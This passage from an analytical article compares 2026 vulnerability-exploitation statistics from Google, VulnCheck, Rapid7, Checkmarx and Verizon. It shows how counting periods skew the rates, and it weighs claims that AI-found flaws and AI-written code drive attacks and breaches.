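Google says attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws over six months, equal to about 1.4% of the 34,904 CVE entries from the same period.

Most of the gap comes from which exploited flaws each organisation counts. VulnCheck includes every flaw that entered its catalogue in the period, even if it had been public for years. Half of these flaws had been public for at least 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Only about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, or 0.6% of the same 34,904 entries. VulnCheck also seems to record more kinds of attack than Google. A third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in content management systems, the software behind many small websites.

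The number of disclosures matters much less. Google's rate implies about 60,800 disclosures in eight months, while Epoch AI counted about 56,900 CVE entries. Using Epoch AI's number would raise Google's rate only to 0.25%.

The period has a larger effect because more than a third of Google's disclosures came in July and August, which gave attackers at most two months to exploit them before the count ended. Attackers will exploit some of these flaws later, which will raise the rate for 2026 disclosures. Neither 0.23% nor 1.4% is the chance that attackers will ever exploit a new flaw.

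This also complicates VulnCheck's reassuring result about flaws that AI helped find. Attackers exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as the same rate as for other flaws. But if the overall rate includes flaws from earlier years and the AI rate covers only recent discoveries, the rates aren't comparable. If both were measured over the same time since publication, attackers might be found to exploit AI-found flaws more often. With only 14 cases, the 95% range for the AI rate is about 0.7% to 2.2%, so it's too early to say. CyberScoop also reports that the big AI search programmes of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI started only in April and May.

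Attackers may want the flaws that AI finds. Google found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. It attributes the difference largely to researchers often pointing their AI tools at important infrastructure. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one of these remote-command flaws in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

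### Has the burden on defenders stayed flat?

Gamblin argues that the growth in CVE entries adds almost no urgent work for defenders. He calls an entry "actionable" if it is in CISA's KEV catalogue or has an EPSS score above 10%. For May to December 2026, he forecast that 47 of GitHub's 7,773 entries (0.6%) and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 (0.7%) would be actionable.

The burden can grow even if the share stays low, since 0.6% of 10,000 entries is twice as many as 0.6% of 5,000. The forecast also covers only two CNAs. Since April, most of the growth in serious entries has come from large vendors such as Microsoft, whose products probably attract more attackers than the average open-source library.

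A bigger problem is that Gamblin classified entries from January to April using data from 1 May. In VulnCheck's catalogue, about 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, 40% within 31 days and half within 80 days. If the flaws in Gamblin's data follow the same pattern, then by 1 May attackers had exploited fewer than half of those they will eventually exploit.

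EPSS predicts attacks, but only for the next 30 days and only from what people already know about a flaw, such as whether someone has published attack code. The age of GitHub's backfilled advisories doesn't solve the problem either, because CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE entry. If a flaw had no entry in 2022, an attack on it that year could not have put it on the list.

The 10% threshold also leaves out small risks that add up. Suppose each of the roughly 10,700 entries that Gamblin expects to be non-actionable has a 0.5% chance of exploitation. Attackers would exploit about 54 of them, nearly as many as the 69 entries in the actionable group.

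A better measure would give every entry the same amount of time, for example by counting how many of each month's entries attackers exploit within 31 days. VulnCheck's figures come close to this, and they support Gamblin up to June. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days held steady in the first half of 2026, although CVE entries rose 48% from a year earlier. But monthly entries more than doubled between June and October, so the number exploited may not have stayed steady.

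Security teams' workload could grow even if the number of exploited flaws stayed flat. They don't know in advance which three of Microsoft's 975 advisories cover flaws that attackers will exploit, so they have to sort through all of them.

### How fast do attackers act?

Security companies report different average times from disclosure to attack. Rapid7 reports an average of three days for severe flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Checkmarx claims that the average fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code*, 2026).

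| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE entry to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Average for high- and critical-severity flaws | 3 days |
| Checkmarx | Average time to exploit | 840 days in 2018, under 2 days in 2026 |

Rapid7 tracked only 43 flaws, and 71% of the exploitation began in the first week. Its three-day average is possible only if it left out old flaws that attackers had just started using, or if "average" means the median. VulnCheck's larger catalogue includes many old flaws, which makes its delay longer.

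Checkmarx's comparison may understate the time between disclosure and attack for 2026. The company published it on 21 May, so any attack on a flaw disclosed that year had to come within 140 days, while an attack on a flaw disclosed in 2018 could come several years later. If Checkmarx grouped flaws by year of disclosure, the average time to attack would fall for recent years even if attackers were no faster.

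VulnCheck's drop from 120 to 80 days is more believable, but it may also be overstated. When the number of new entries grows quickly, a larger share of known flaws is recent, so exploited flaws will tend to be more recent too.

By contrast, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of the CVE entry rose from 24% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, then fell to 23% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figures therefore suggest that attackers are getting faster mainly with flaws that are already public. Not all flaws exploited by the day of their CVE entry are zero-days. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors sometimes announce a flaw before it has a CVE entry, and attackers start using it in between. VulnCheck's 29% for 2025 comes to about 256 flaws, while Google counted 90 zero-days that year.

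### What else changes the number of attacks

AI can make attacks more common while software gets safer. In the earlier example, AI tools raised discoveries from 10,000 to 40,000 a year and cut the stock from 100,000 flaws to 70,000. Suppose attackers used to exploit 1% of newly published flaws, or 100 a year. AI now helps them turn patches into attacks, but there are more flaws than they can use, so they exploit 0.5% of the 40,000, or 200 a year. The number of exploited flaws has doubled even though the stock has fallen by 30%.

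Faster attackers also reach more machines. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to turn a patch into an attack, only a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If AI cuts this to five days, 89% are still vulnerable. The same flaw then does far more damage, although the code is no worse. Slow patching has a similar effect. A third of the flaws in Rosendahl's KEV data date from 2025 or earlier, which he takes as a sign of patching delays.

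The number of attacks also depends on who the attackers are and what they want. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that Google traced the first use of 15 zero-days in 2025 to commercial spyware companies, and 12 to governments. The spyware companies mostly attack phones and browsers, while Chinese state groups prefer firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. If one spyware company went out of business, the number of zero-days used against phones might fall without any change to the phones.

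Records of attacks include only those that someone noticed. Google warns that its zero-day counts may miss cases and can change as investigators discover old incidents. In ITPro's article, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says zero-days may have risen only slightly because AI is not yet good at finding important unknown flaws, or because attackers are using it successfully without anyone noticing. He thinks the second is less likely because so many defenders are searching with the same tools. His guess is reasonable, but the count would be the same under either explanation.

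It is also hard to know how much attackers use AI. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and its vice president Christiaan Beek concludes that AI has caused an explosion in discovery but not in exploitation. The 8% is probably a minimum, because investigators usually see the attack but not the attacker's conversations with an AI.

Attack records miss some of the same flaws as the CVE catalogue. If criminals attack the shopkeeper's AI-written delivery app, the flaw they exploit won't appear in CISA's catalogue, because it has no CVE entry.

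### The 31% of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, more than began any other way. The previous year's figure was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon's data don't support attributing the 31% to AI-written code, as Chris Wysopal of Veracode does (Wysopal (2026), in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*).

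The 31% is a share of the known ways attackers got in, after Verizon excludes breaches caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access. It can rise because other kinds of attack become less common. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches start with a vulnerability. If the other 80 fall to 45, the share rises to 31%, even though the number that start with a vulnerability hasn't changed. A fall in other attacks probably isn't the whole explanation, since Verizon examined more breaches than ever before, but that total also depends on which organisations contribute data.

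The breaches date from late 2024 to late 2025. AI tools were already writing some code by then, so flaws in that code could have contributed. But attackers could exploit those flaws only after people had released and installed the code, and much of the software companies ran in 2025 was older.

Slow patching is a better-supported explanation. Organisations fully fixed a smaller share of the flaws in CISA's catalogue than the year before, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) identifies this as the problem. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) also says the researchers blame patching more than AI assistance. Infosecurity Magazine instead emphasises attackers' use of AI. Any of these explanations could produce the same 31% even if nobody had used AI to write code.

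ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest enterprise security risk* reports an even stronger claim from the security company Aikido, that AI-generated code causes one in five breaches and makes up 24% of production code. If only 31% of breaches start with a vulnerability, AI-generated code would have to cause about two thirds of those to account for one in five breaches overall. AI-generated code can also lead to breaches in other ways, such as by leaking passwords, but the claim still seems implausible without a list of the breaches and the code behind them.

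To test such claims, researchers would need to identify the exploited flaw in each breach, find the commit that introduced it and determine whether AI wrote that code. Many of the flaws are in closed-source products, so the vendors would have to trace the code's origin. Researchers would also need to know what share of the comparable code in the same products came from AI.

Suppose researchers trace 200 exploited flaws and find that 150 entered the code before the vendors started using AI, and that AI wrote 10 of the other 50. If each flaw caused the same number of breaches, AI-written code would account for 5% of the breaches that started with a vulnerability. Those make up 31% of all breaches in Verizon's data, so AI-written code would account for about 1.5% of the total. If AI also wrote a fifth of the comparable new code, its code would be no more likely to lead to a breach than code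 written by people.

One flaw can cause far more breaches than another. In 2025, for example, the criminal group Cl0p ran an extortion campaign that exploited flaws in a single Oracle product. Researchers should therefore report results both per flaw and per breach.

A modest start would be to check how many of Vibe Security Radar's 78 AI-linked flaws are in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue. This would leave out any flaws the Radar missed, but it would show whether attackers have used any already traced to AI-written code.
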